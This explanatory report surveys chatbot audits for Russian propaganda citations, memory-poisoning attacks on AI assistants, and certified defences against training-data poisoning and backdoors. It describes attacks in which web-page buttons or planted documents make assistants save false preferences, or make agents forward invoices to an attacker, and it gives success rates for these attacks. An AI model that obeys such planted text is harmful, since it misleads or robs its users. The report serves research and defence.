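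In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard questioned ten chatbots about 15 of the Pravda network's false stories. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false stories 33% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots on similar claims a few weeks later and found that 5% of responses repeated them.

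Three further audits looked beyond the Pravda network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), used questions about the war in Ukraine in general. The British think tank Demos used 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a group founded by the Wagner mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and now under EU and US sanctions. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), used claims that mainstream outlets had hardly covered.

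| Audit | Answers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | From ten chatbots | The answer repeats a false story from the network | About 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 416 from four chatbots | The answer supports a false claim | 5% |
| | | The answer cites a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD, October 2025 | 300 from four chatbots | The answer cites any source tied to the Russian state | 18% |
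| Demos, July 2026 | About 3,000 from five models | The answer repeats or supports the group's claims | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 from two models | The answer repeats a contested or false claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |

None of these percentages tells us how often ordinary users meet propaganda, because the researchers chose questions likely to bring it up.

Differences in the questions alone can't easily explain the gap between the first two audits. Of the 13 questions Alyukov's team used, five came from NewsGuard, five matched obscure stories that only Pravda sites had published, and just three concerned well-known falsehoods. How the answers were counted may matter more. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that mentioned it and flagged it as disinformation. Outsiders can't check how much difference this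 made, because NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules. NewsGuard also tested several chatbots that Alyukov's team did not.

NewsGuard's later audits show that such figures can change sharply. Its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a "fail rate" of 25%, down from 40% a month earlier. The 25% consists of answers with false claims (20%) and non-answers (5%). The eleven chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, so the choice of claims probably explains part of the drop.

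The wording of a question also strongly affects how often chatbots cite state sources. In a study by ISD, these sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones, and 24% of answers to "malicious" ones, in which a supposed journalist demanded material to support a fixed opinion. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

In the Demos study, 52% of answers rejected or refuted the claims, and another 30.9% discussed the subject without saying that the information came from a sanctioned source, according to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*. In one example, Mistral Small 3.2 cited the group on supposed cryptocurrency mining by Ukraine's president. OpenAI replied that the model Demos had tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, was no longer in use and had been available only to developers, never in ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to apply the result to ChatGPT, but it doesn't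 affect the results for the other four companies' models, and developers may have built GPT-4.1 Mini into their own products.

Audits should also compare chatbots with what people would otherwise have read. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard of how chatbots and search engines answered 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and did better than ordinary search results. The AI summaries shown above search results did worse than the ordinary results below them.

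### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from the narrow questions, and none from the three about well-known falsehoods. Like the hot-dog page, these stories had almost no competing coverage. Only four of the 34 answers cited the site to support the false claim. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or disputed, but about ten presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives an invented story more credit than it deserves.

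This is good evidence that flooding the web had not changed what those chatbots wrote about well-covered events. It is weaker evidence against grooming in general because, as Alyukov's team accepts, people can also create data voids on purpose, for example by inventing a story. The sample is also small, since the 416 answers come from 13 questions asked 32 times each.

In its study, GDI tested models on such a gap by asking whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim that appeared only on Russian state-aligned sites. Mistral Large's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in one answer but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media.

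Across all the questions, the two models repeated the claims at about the same rate. When Mistral repeated a claim, it stated the claim as fact 48% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude. This is about 34% and 20% of all answers on contested claims, a much more useful measure of false output than the 70% in the table.

### What assistants told Latvia's Russian speakers

The largest of these studies comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) in Riga. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers that Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews gave to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. They counted the answers that cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state, and ran a comparison with the Swedish election of the same year.

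| Language of the question | Latvia | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 20.9% |
| English | 9.8% | 0.6% or less |
| Latvian or Swedish | 4.0% | 0.6% or less |

Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that only 44 of the 4,531 hostile citations, or 1%, led to the Pravda network. The assistants mostly cited openly Russian sources, such as the Russian Foreign Ministry and the state outlet Sputnik, along with the online encyclopedia Ruwiki and long-established Russian-language websites.

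StratCom's view of the cause changed during the project. According to BB.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается* (2026), its director, Jānis Sārts, said in September that someone had most likely poisoned the models deliberately, because a test in another country had shown no similar effect. In its November report, StratCom found a similar effect in Sweden and no increase as the Latvian election approached. It therefore attributes the difference mainly to how assistants select sources in Russian, and Latvia's higher figure to Russia's long effort to influence Russian speakers abroad.

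Data voids do not explain these results well, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. They appeared in 54.3% of answers about history, language and minorities and in 52.9% of answers about the parties' positions. For example, journalists, courts and international bodies have covered minority rights in Latvia for decades.

The explanation could still partly hold if reliable sources are scarce in a particular language rather than on a particular subject. Search systems tend to favour sources in the language of the question, and independent coverage of Latvian politics may be much thinner in Russian than in Latvian. To test this, researchers would have to count the reliable Russian-language pages that each assistant could have cited but didn't. Until then, the two studies are best read as describing different sources, with Pravda sites appearing when hardly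 anyone else has written about a claim and established state outlets appearing even when many others have.

Wording mattered here too: 80% of answers cited a hostile-state source when the question was about discrimination against Russian speakers, compared with 56.7% for a neutral question about minority-language rights. The rate also varied widely by assistant. For Russian questions about Latvia, it was 57.5% for Gemini, 41.4% for Claude, 20% for AI Overviews and 16.8% for OpenAI Search. A ranking from one audit is a poor guide to the next, since ISD had found a year earlier that Gemini cited the fewest state sources, and Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), a four-question test, had also rated it the "cleanest".

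The StratCom researchers found the answers generally factual, so the number of citations doesn't show how many answers were false. An answer that cites the Russian Foreign Ministry for the ministry's own position, for example, may be accurate. But readers often can't tell whose position an answer is giving. Of 773 answers that relied on selected Russian state outlets, only 42 named the outlet in the main text. A program that saves only the main text of the others loses their source.

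### The estimate of 500,000 answers a month

The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine every month. It calculated this figure by multiplying four quantities, each of which involves an assumption.

The first is the number of visits to chatbots for news. The organisation multiplied each country's population by the percentage of people there who use chatbots for news, taken from a Reuters survey. This assumes one visit per user per month, which is probably far too low. It also applies the survey's percentage to everyone, including small children.

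The second quantity is the share of those visits that concern Ukraine, which the organisation estimated from Google Trends. Google Trends scores search terms by relative popularity, and the organisation treats a term's score divided by the total of all the scores as its share. In its example, "Trump" scores 50 and "FIFA World Cup" scores 100, so "Trump" gets 50/150, or 33%. Adding a third topic with a score of 100 would reduce that share to 50/250, or 20%, even if people searched for "Trump" just as often. The result therefore depends on which topics are on the list. The method also assumes that people ask chatbots about the same things they search for on Google, and it misses questions about the war that mention neither Ukraine nor Russia.

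The third is the number of questions per visit. The organisation used an average for all subjects. It suggests that people may ask more questions about a complicated war, but it has no data on this.

The last figure, ISD's 18%, probably makes the estimate too high, because two-thirds of ISD's questions were biased or malicious. Using the 11% rate for neutral questions lowers the total to about 308,000. However, ISD did not test questions in Russian, and the StratCom study suggests that the rate for Russian speakers in the EU could be considerably higher.

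"Influenced" also overstates the finding, because ISD counted citations, not whether the answers agreed with the sources they cited. The total does not measure the effect of the Pravda network either. The estimate implies about 2.8 million answers about Ukraine a month. In ISD's sample, at most two in every 300 answers contained a Pravda link. At that rate, roughly 19,000 answers a month would contain one, but two links are far too few to support a reliable figure.

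The organisation calls its total a conservative baseline. But some of the assumptions raise the number and others lower it, all by unknown amounts, so the total is better treated as a rough guess than as a minimum.

### Citations and training data

A citation usually means that the chatbot found a page while answering, so it doesn't prove that anyone has corrupted the model's training data. On October 20, 2026, during the US midterm campaign, a fake video falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published less than two weeks later, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated falsehoods from the video, which it links to Russia. That is too soon for training data to be the likely source, as it was with the first answers about bixonimania. However,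 a model that learned a false story in training could repeat it without citing anything.

To show that training data is responsible, researchers would first have to find the network's articles in a training corpus, because most planted text never gets past the crawler and filters, as Graf and colleagues found for comments. They would then train copies of a model with and without the articles and compare their answers. For a commercial chatbot, researchers can turn off web search and check whether it still makes the claims or can complete distinctive sentences from the articles.

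In six studies reported in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined state-coordinated media in open training corpora, then ran training experiments and audited commercial models. They found Chinese state-coordinated text in the corpora, and further training on it made models more favourable to the Chinese government. They conclude that government control of the media already affects what language models write. Messing, a co-author, later reported that newer models complete phrases from state media substantially more often than the models in the paper. The audits of Russian material described above include no evidence of this kind for the Pravda network.

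State media can make up a larger share of a corpus without publishing more. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large public corpus, for pages from state and public broadcasters and news agencies. Among the English pages they found, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They link the latest jump to independent publishers blocking crawlers from their sites. These percentages use the 2025 classification of outlets for every year; with the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

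All state media together made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, but 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones. In those two languages, nearly 60% of the state-media pages came from controlled outlets. Li and colleagues also had models retrieve a country's state media and then answer questions about territorial disputes. The answers moved towards that country's claims, so citing such sources can affect content as well as credibility.

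### Blocking sources

The simplest defence is a blocklist, a list of sites that a crawler or chatbot must ignore. The developers of TildeOpen, a Latvian model for 34 European languages, used one on their training data. They removed pages from the Pravda network and from Russian state outlets whose distribution the EU has banned since 2022, and they regard this as a legal duty rather than an editorial choice (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, *TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

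They filtered the Russian-language text further, because Russian law punishes public opposition to the war and leaves the official view overrepresented online. Software sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups by topic, and the team deleted the groups about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. Filtering by topic can also delete independent Russian journalism on the same subjects. The team did not train a second model without the filters or test the finished one for political bias, so nobody knows how much the filtering changed its answers.

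The evidence on what blocklists miss is better. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had trained coders read 2,183 search results from January 2024 in nine languages and judge whether each one supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist combined from four public lists caught only 35% of the supporting pages, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative. Of the supporting pages it missed, 69% were on mainstream news sites or the sites of governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

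That result partly reflects a broad definition of support. One missed page was a commentary in the German newspaper taz arguing that sanctions were hurting Europe. An opinion that the Kremlin shares is not necessarily false, and a chatbot that blocked it would suppress ordinary debate. GPT-5.4, which judged the text instead of the source, found 69% of the supportive pages. Of the pages it flagged, 73% were supportive, though the coders agreed only moderately with one another.

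GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude's web search. The list cut the number of answers that drew on search results including those sites from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). Blocking sites doesn't fill the gap in coverage, and the claim may still appear on sites that are not on the list. In the ISD study, ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT in answers in three languages, but the link led to a copy on an Azerbaijani website.

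The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still give users access to content from outlets banned in the EU. Maristany de las Casas recommends that companies either block such sources or label them with their ownership and background. Labels are better when a user asks about Russia's official position, because a chatbot can hardly answer without citing the Russian government. But to label the copy on the Azerbaijani site correctly, the software would have to recognise RT's text as well as RT's web address.

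## Instructions planted in the memory of AI assistants

Many AI assistants now keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. An outsider who gets a false note saved, such as one that names a certain website as the user's favourite source, can influence answers weeks later, and a blocklist has no effect on that note.

### What an assistant saves and when it reads it back

A language model retains nothing between conversations, so the software around it provides memory by storing text and adding it to later prompts. Willison (2024) describes the first version of ChatGPT's memory, which gave the model a tool for writing short notes that then appeared in the context of future conversations. If a user mentions a nut allergy, the model can save a note about it. When the user asks about oat bars a month later, the software includes the note in the prompt, and the model suggests bars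 without nuts.

In April 2025, ChatGPT also began to use past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. It kept a detailed summary of them in the prompt, though Willison had guessed that it searched old chats when needed, as in RAG. He had to restart one experiment because ChatGPT had picked up his location from earlier chats. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* shows entries from such a summary, including the user's name and profession, with a confidence rating for each.

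OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that memory can draw on files and connected email accounts and may shape the wording of web searches. A false preference stored in memory could therefore affect which pages ChatGPT finds as well as what it writes about them.

Some assistants put every saved entry in the prompt. Others pick the entries closest in meaning to the question, or have a second model choose them. In each case, the model may have no way to tell a note dictated by the user from one planted by a web page. An instruction planted in a database record works only when the assistant reads that record, but a planted memory can take effect long after the page that carried it is gone. A security specialist quoted by O'Flaherty (2026) in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* contrasts this persistence with ordinary prompt injection, which typically stops working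 when the conversation ends.

### Buttons that write to memory

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were using this weakness for advertising, a practice the researchers called AI recommendation poisoning. It relies on the "Summarize with AI" buttons that many websites now display. Each button links to an assistant through a web address that contains a prompt, so clicking it opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in.

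Suppose Tarn Foods puts a button under an article about breakfast that sends a prompt to the reader's AI assistant. The prompt asks for a summary, which the reader wants, but also tells the assistant to remember Tarn Foods as a trusted source on food safety. If the assistant complies and the reader asks a month later about recalled oat bars, it may base its answer on the company's own statements. A rule against obeying instructions in web pages would not stop this, because the request reaches the assistant as a message from the user.

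Microsoft found the prompts by reviewing links to AI services in email traffic over 60 days. It counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. (An AI-generated entry in a public incident database, the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, misreports this as more than 50 companies.) Some prompts contained a complete sales pitch, and one came from a security vendor. The real number of companies is probably higher, because an email search misses buttons whose links nobody emailed.

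The idea was about eight months old. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) promoted it to marketers as "SEO for AI memory" (SEO is search engine optimisation) and offered a free link generator. Search Engine Journal objected that users can't tell from the link that it will write to their assistant's memory.

### What the buttons achieved

Microsoft counted attempts, but its report does not give the number of people who clicked or of memories that changed, and it does not identify any recommendation that changed as a result. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

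The method can work, at least in a demonstration. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes Microsoft's screenshots of an assistant's memory after a click on a button from a fictitious website. The memory lists the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. In Copilot, however, Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported earlier.

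Marketers have little evidence of success either. Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, written by a consultant to food bloggers, found no evidence that the buttons increase citations by chatbots at scale. On one food site, readers clicked 745 times for a summary and 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 in one winter to 1,835 in a later one, but the site had also added written summaries to some of its pages, and more people may have been using ChatGPT.

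A changed recommendation is also hard to detect. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, examined 1,536 answers to real shopping questions and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. Someone who sees Tarn Foods recommended once can't tell whether a planted memory caused it. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same question many times both with and without the planted memory.

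### From a document to a false memory

In laboratory experiments reported in *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. The attacker controlled only the document, such as a news article or a legal filing that the user asked the assistant to read. A program improved the planted text by trial and error. Of the false memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or character, and 200 concerned actions, such as where to send files.

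The table shows how often each model saved a false memory and how often the model used that memory when software supplied it for a later question on a related subject.

| Model | Preference saved | Preference used | Action saved | Action used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
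| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

For the whole attack to work, the model must save the memory, the software must retrieve it, and the model must use it. The software retrieved saved memories for 90% to 98% of related questions. Multiplying the three rates for a planted preference in Claude (64% × 91% × 69%) gives about 40%. Across the six models, the researchers put the overall success rate at 41% to 74% for preferences and 3% to 66% for actions.

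The overall rate on questions about unrelated subjects was at most 1% for preferences and 5% for actions. So a false entry can come up in a conversation unrelated to the page it came from, but it seldom affects questions outside its subject. An entry about a trusted source for all health advice would probably do more damage than one about a single vitamin pill.

The team also tried 25 attacks on each of three live services. ChatGPT and Claude each saved 24 of the false memories, and Kimi saved 22. These attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the results confirm that real products are vulnerable but are weak evidence of how often a new attack would succeed.

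### When the memory already holds genuine entries

*Hidden in Memory* measured single steps and short conversations, but an assistant that someone has used for a year has many genuine memories. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on health records and found that genuine memories already in place "dramatically reduce" the attack's effectiveness.

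*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured this reduction for five open-source memory systems. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The researchers planted one text in something the agent read during the first task and did not intervene again. In the table, a run is one series of tasks, and it counts as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task.

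| Memory system | Empty memory, one kind of work: later tasks affected, runs affected | About 48 earlier conversations, mixed work: later tasks affected, runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0%, 71.0% | 4.7%, 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 9.3%, 30.1% | 1.5%, 12.9% |
| Letta | 46.3%, 50.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0%, 39.8% | 2.6%, 21.8% |
| Memora | 29.8%, 66.7% | 5.3%, 45.2% |

Part of the drop comes from mixing different kinds of work. But adding the earlier conversations still lowered the share of affected tasks in all five systems when both sets of runs had mixed work. Genuine entries compete with the planted one for retrieval, much as correct passages compete with false documents in a chatbot's searchable collection. For Letta, the planted content came up in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%.

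With Memora, the attacker succeeded in only one in 19 later tasks, but the runs were long enough that nearly half of them contained at least one success.

The planted content also multiplied. When an agent follows a false instruction, it may save a record of what it did, and that record becomes a second memory supporting the first. In A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one such record. Deleting only the original entry would have left these records in place.

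Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. This creates a tradeoff for developers, because the same behavior makes an assistant seem attentive.

### Advertisers and criminals

Every case in Microsoft's report involved a real business. The consultant writing for Search Engine Land argues that a visible prompt, which the user can read and edit before sending, is closer to a bookmark than to an attack, and that only hidden instructions are deceptive. That is fair if the user reads the prompt. But Microsoft describes prompts that run as soon as someone clicks, and a person who clicks on "Summarize" expects a summary. In Microsoft's demonstration, the assistant saved the website's claim about itself as the user's own preference, which is a false record even if the website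 is good.

A criminal can use the same method with a different sentence. Yang and colleagues describe an email that misstates a user's preference so that an agent forwards outgoing invoices to the attacker. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that remembers the false preference might forward every invoice from then on.

Several of the prompts that Microsoft found promoted health or financial sites. A biased recipe recommendation does little harm, but bad advice about a medicine or a pension can do lasting harm, and few users know enough to notice the bias. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a business owner who puts the company's reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice, but reports no actual loss of this kind. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may treat the comments below its articles the same way,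 though anyone can write them.

Unlike a poisoned training corpus, a planted memory normally affects only one user, but it can be carried over when that user switches to another company's product. Willison reproduces a prompt that Anthropic gives to people moving to Claude, which they use to get their old assistant to list every memory it has stored. The requested format includes each memory's date and text but not its origin, so a planted instruction would arrive mixed in with the user's own.

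### Filters, confirmation and deletion

The table compares the protections in Microsoft's report with those on OpenAI's help page.

| Protection | Microsoft Copilot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of suspicious prompts | Yes, for known patterns | Not mentioned |
| Confirmation before each save | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Viewing and deleting entries | Yes | Yes, though the summary is incomplete |
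| Origin of each entry | Not mentioned | Partly, in a "Sources" display |
| Automatic expiry of saved memories | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Microsoft also gives companies a search that finds links to AI assistants with words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite" in the linked prompt. The search would flag an innocent request to cite sources, and it would miss a prompt that relied on "always", which Microsoft tells users to watch for but left off the list. A stricter rule would bar assistants from saving anything to memory from a prompt that arrived through a link, whatever its wording. Website owners currently risk little by adding such buttons, because Google's spam rules on AI answers cover only Google Search.

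Text planted in documents needs other filters. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models not to save memories from outside content, GPT-5.5 still saved 95% of the false preferences. Instructions refined by software cut that rate to 1% and Kimi's to 6%, but Kimi's rose to 65% once the attacker adapted to them. Combining the original instruction with markers that label outside text as untrusted kept GPT-5.5 and Kimi below 4%, but DeepSeek still saved more than half of the false preferences. The markers would not help against a button, because its prompt looks like the user's own message.

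An assistant could deal with both routes by showing users the exact entry and asking for approval before saving it. Users would soon tire of approving trivial entries, such as their taste in music, so the assistant might ask only when an entry names a company, recommends a source or gives a standing instruction. Confirmation is harder to add to systems such as Mem0, in which a separate program can write the memories after the assistant has answered.

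Users can delete a planted memory only if they find it. Copilot shows a list of saved memories, but ChatGPT's newer system replaces its list with a continually updated summary, which OpenAI warns may leave things out. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and the option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved memory fully, the user has to delete the entry, the chat it came from, and any other copies.

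ChatGPT's "Sources" display can show which past chat, file or email contributed to an answer, although OpenAI says it may not show everything. This helps trace a memory planted by a document. If a button on a website planted the memory, the display might lead back to a chat where the user appears to have asked ChatGPT to remember the company. To identify the source, the record would also have to show that the words came from a link and which website it was on.

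Automatic checks of stored entries are at an early stage. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested a defense that scores entries for trust and gradually gives older ones less weight. It blocked every entry when the threshold was too strict and missed subtle attacks when it was too loose. Another method, A-MemGuard, looks for memories that are inconsistent with the others. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, point out that A-MemGuard compares lines of reasoning, so it cannot check a memory that stores only facts.

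Deleting memory entries after a set time would limit the damage from planted text that nobody notices. In *MemoryDojo*'s runs with mixed work, the planted text lost influence over time in four of the five systems even without a time limit, but in Letta it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later. Applying the same limit to every entry would also delete facts the user needs the assistant to remember, such as a nut allergy. Entries that came from a web page, an email or a link could expire after a few weeks unless the user confirmed them, while facts that the user typed could stay.

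## Defences that apply across the cases

Some defences work on several kinds of data because they don't depend on recognising bad text. They limit how much one document can change, restrict what untrusted text can influence, or keep the records an owner needs for repairs. Other defences are more specific. For example, a filter for invisible characters can't recognise a forged medical paper, and a read-only database account can't prevent a planted mistranslation.

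### Splitting the data and counting votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed training many classifiers instead of one. A program computes a number from each training example, uses it to put the example into one of, say, 101 parts, and trains a separate classifier on each part. All 101 classifiers then vote on the label for a new message, and the most common label wins. Because the number depends only on the example itself, a planted document can't push other documents into different parts. It can corrupt only the classifier trained on the part it lands in.

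Suppose 70 classifiers label a recall notice "product recall" and 31 label it "advertising". The worst that one planted document can do is switch one classifier from the first label to the second, which makes the vote 69 to 32. The gap was 39 and is now 37. Each further document can shrink it by another two votes, so after *r* planted documents the first label still wins as long as

70 − 31 − 2*r* > 0

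With 19 planted documents, the vote is at worst 51 to 50 and the label doesn't change, but with 20 it could be 50 to 51. In general, *r* planted documents cannot make a winner with *a* votes lose to a runner-up with *b* votes if *r* is less than (*a* − *b*)/2. A rule fixed in advance settles ties.

The guarantee holds whatever the planted documents contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Planting twenty documents might still fail, because each would have to land in a different part and switch a classifier that had voted for the winner. An edit to an existing document counts as two changes, because the original leaves one part and the new version may join another, so the same vote is safe against only nine edits. The guarantee is only that the attack will not change the result, so if the 70 classifiers were wrong before the attack, the result stays wrong.

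Splitting the data makes each classifier worse, because it learns from fewer examples. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on images.

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Planted or removed images that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
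| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

A classifier can learn something about digits from only 50 examples. Photographs are harder, and adding parts beyond a certain point reduced protection because the weaker classifiers disagreed more often. If the attacker can change only the labels, the classifiers can share what they learn from the unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be split. With 1,000 parts, this version kept 89% accuracy on the photographs, and its predictions for half the test images withstood 392 changed labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from fewer parts by also calculating how many changed labels each classifier can resist.

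This defence is hard to apply to pretraining. To guarantee that 250 planted documents, the number that worked in Souly's experiment, could not change an answer, a developer would need at least 501 models that all gave the same answer. If those models split the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly's largest model, each would get about half a billion, less than a twentieth of what the smallest model in the experiment had.

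The method suits smaller sets of labelled text better. It also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), a variant worked best of the defences compared, but it needed a very large amount of computation.

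### Splitting words instead of documents

An attacker who plants a trigger in 10% of the training documents will reach nearly every part. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) splits the words rather than the documents. A hash function assigns every word in the language to one of a few groups, and each classifier receives only the words in its own group. "Screenplay", the trigger in the film-review example, would always fall into the same group, so its presence in the text can mislead only one classifier, however many reviews contain it. The software also sorts the words within each group, so an attacker can't use word order as a trigger.

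The vote then works as before, with trigger words in place of planted documents. Seven groups can withstand a trigger of at most three words. The table compares the two ways of splitting when the trigger is one word. It gives the share of test texts guaranteed the correct label when 1% or 10% of the training texts are poisoned.

| Task | Splitting documents | Splitting words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0%, 0% | 39%, 36% |
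| Abusive messages | 12%, 0% | 62%, 60% |
| News topics | 0%, 0% | 76%, 75% |

The drawback is that no classifier receives a whole sentence. If "not" and "good" are in different groups, neither classifier has enough information to identify the review as negative. In one test on the abusive-message data with seven groups, accuracy on texts without a trigger was 76%, compared with 97% for an ordinary classifier. Every group also includes the wrong labels from the poisoned examples, so heavier poisoning still weakens the defence. When the poisoning rate rose from 10% to 30% of the training texts, the guaranteed share in that test fell from 56% to 22%.

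Pei and colleagues also built a version that gives each classifier the full text to label. It has no guarantee but loses only two to three points of accuracy on clean data. On the abusive messages, it cut the success rate of a word trigger from 99.8% to 12.1%. A trigger based on sentence structure still worked 44.2% of the time, down from 98.2%.

### From labels to free text

Votes are much harder to count when models write sentences than when they all choose from the same short list. If three models are asked what Tarn Foods recalled, they might answer "oat bars", "Tarn's oat bars" and "The company has recalled its oat bars". They agree, but a program that compares the strings counts three different answers with one vote each. Long answers make this worse, because two models seldom choose the same hundred words. An early change in an answer can also alter everything after it, because a language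 model chooses each token based on the ones before.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time. All the models then continue from the winning token and so produce a single answer. The guarantee for a passage is the weakest guarantee among its tokens.

They distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that an attacker with a given number of planted examples can't change any token. Validity means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output, which is often what matters. Suppose 70 of 101 models continue "Tarn Foods recalls oat" with "bars", 31 with "biscuits" and none with "cakes". As before, 20 planted examples might replace "bars" with "biscuits". But even 34 would not produce "cakes", because "bars" would still lead "cakes" by at least 36 votes to 34. A company that mainly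 fears one false answer can therefore get a stronger guarantee than one that wants every word to stay the same.

In the larger of two experiments, the researchers taught a model with 1 billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and trained a separate copy of the model on each part. For the typical request, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the total, to make the system call a different tool. Together, the 500 models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. There is no figure for one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting them is unknown. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Retraining only the last three layers of each model made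 answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54%, and the minimum number of examples an attacker would have to corrupt for the typical request fell to 163.

The second experiment used examples of better and worse chatbot answers, divided into 20 parts, and models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

| Guarantee | 1 corrupted example | 9 corrupted examples |
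|---|---|---|
| The first token can't change | 86–95% of prompts | 10–46% |
| Average length that can't change | about 6 tokens | half a token or less |
| The first token can't become that of a chosen harmful answer | 100% of prompts | 26–55% |
| Average length protected from that harmful answer | 20–25 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

With nine corrupted examples, a run-off vote improved the top row to between 42% and 62%. The paper's most impressive figure, more than 90% protection against nine corrupted examples, applies to a batch of 100 prompts that the attacker has to corrupt with the same nine examples. The guarantee covers how many prompts stay safe, but not which ones.

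Some of the protection also comes from poor answers, because twenty models that all refuse to help in the same words are very stable. Ghitu and Wicker found that the models often gave stock replies like this, especially when each had little data.

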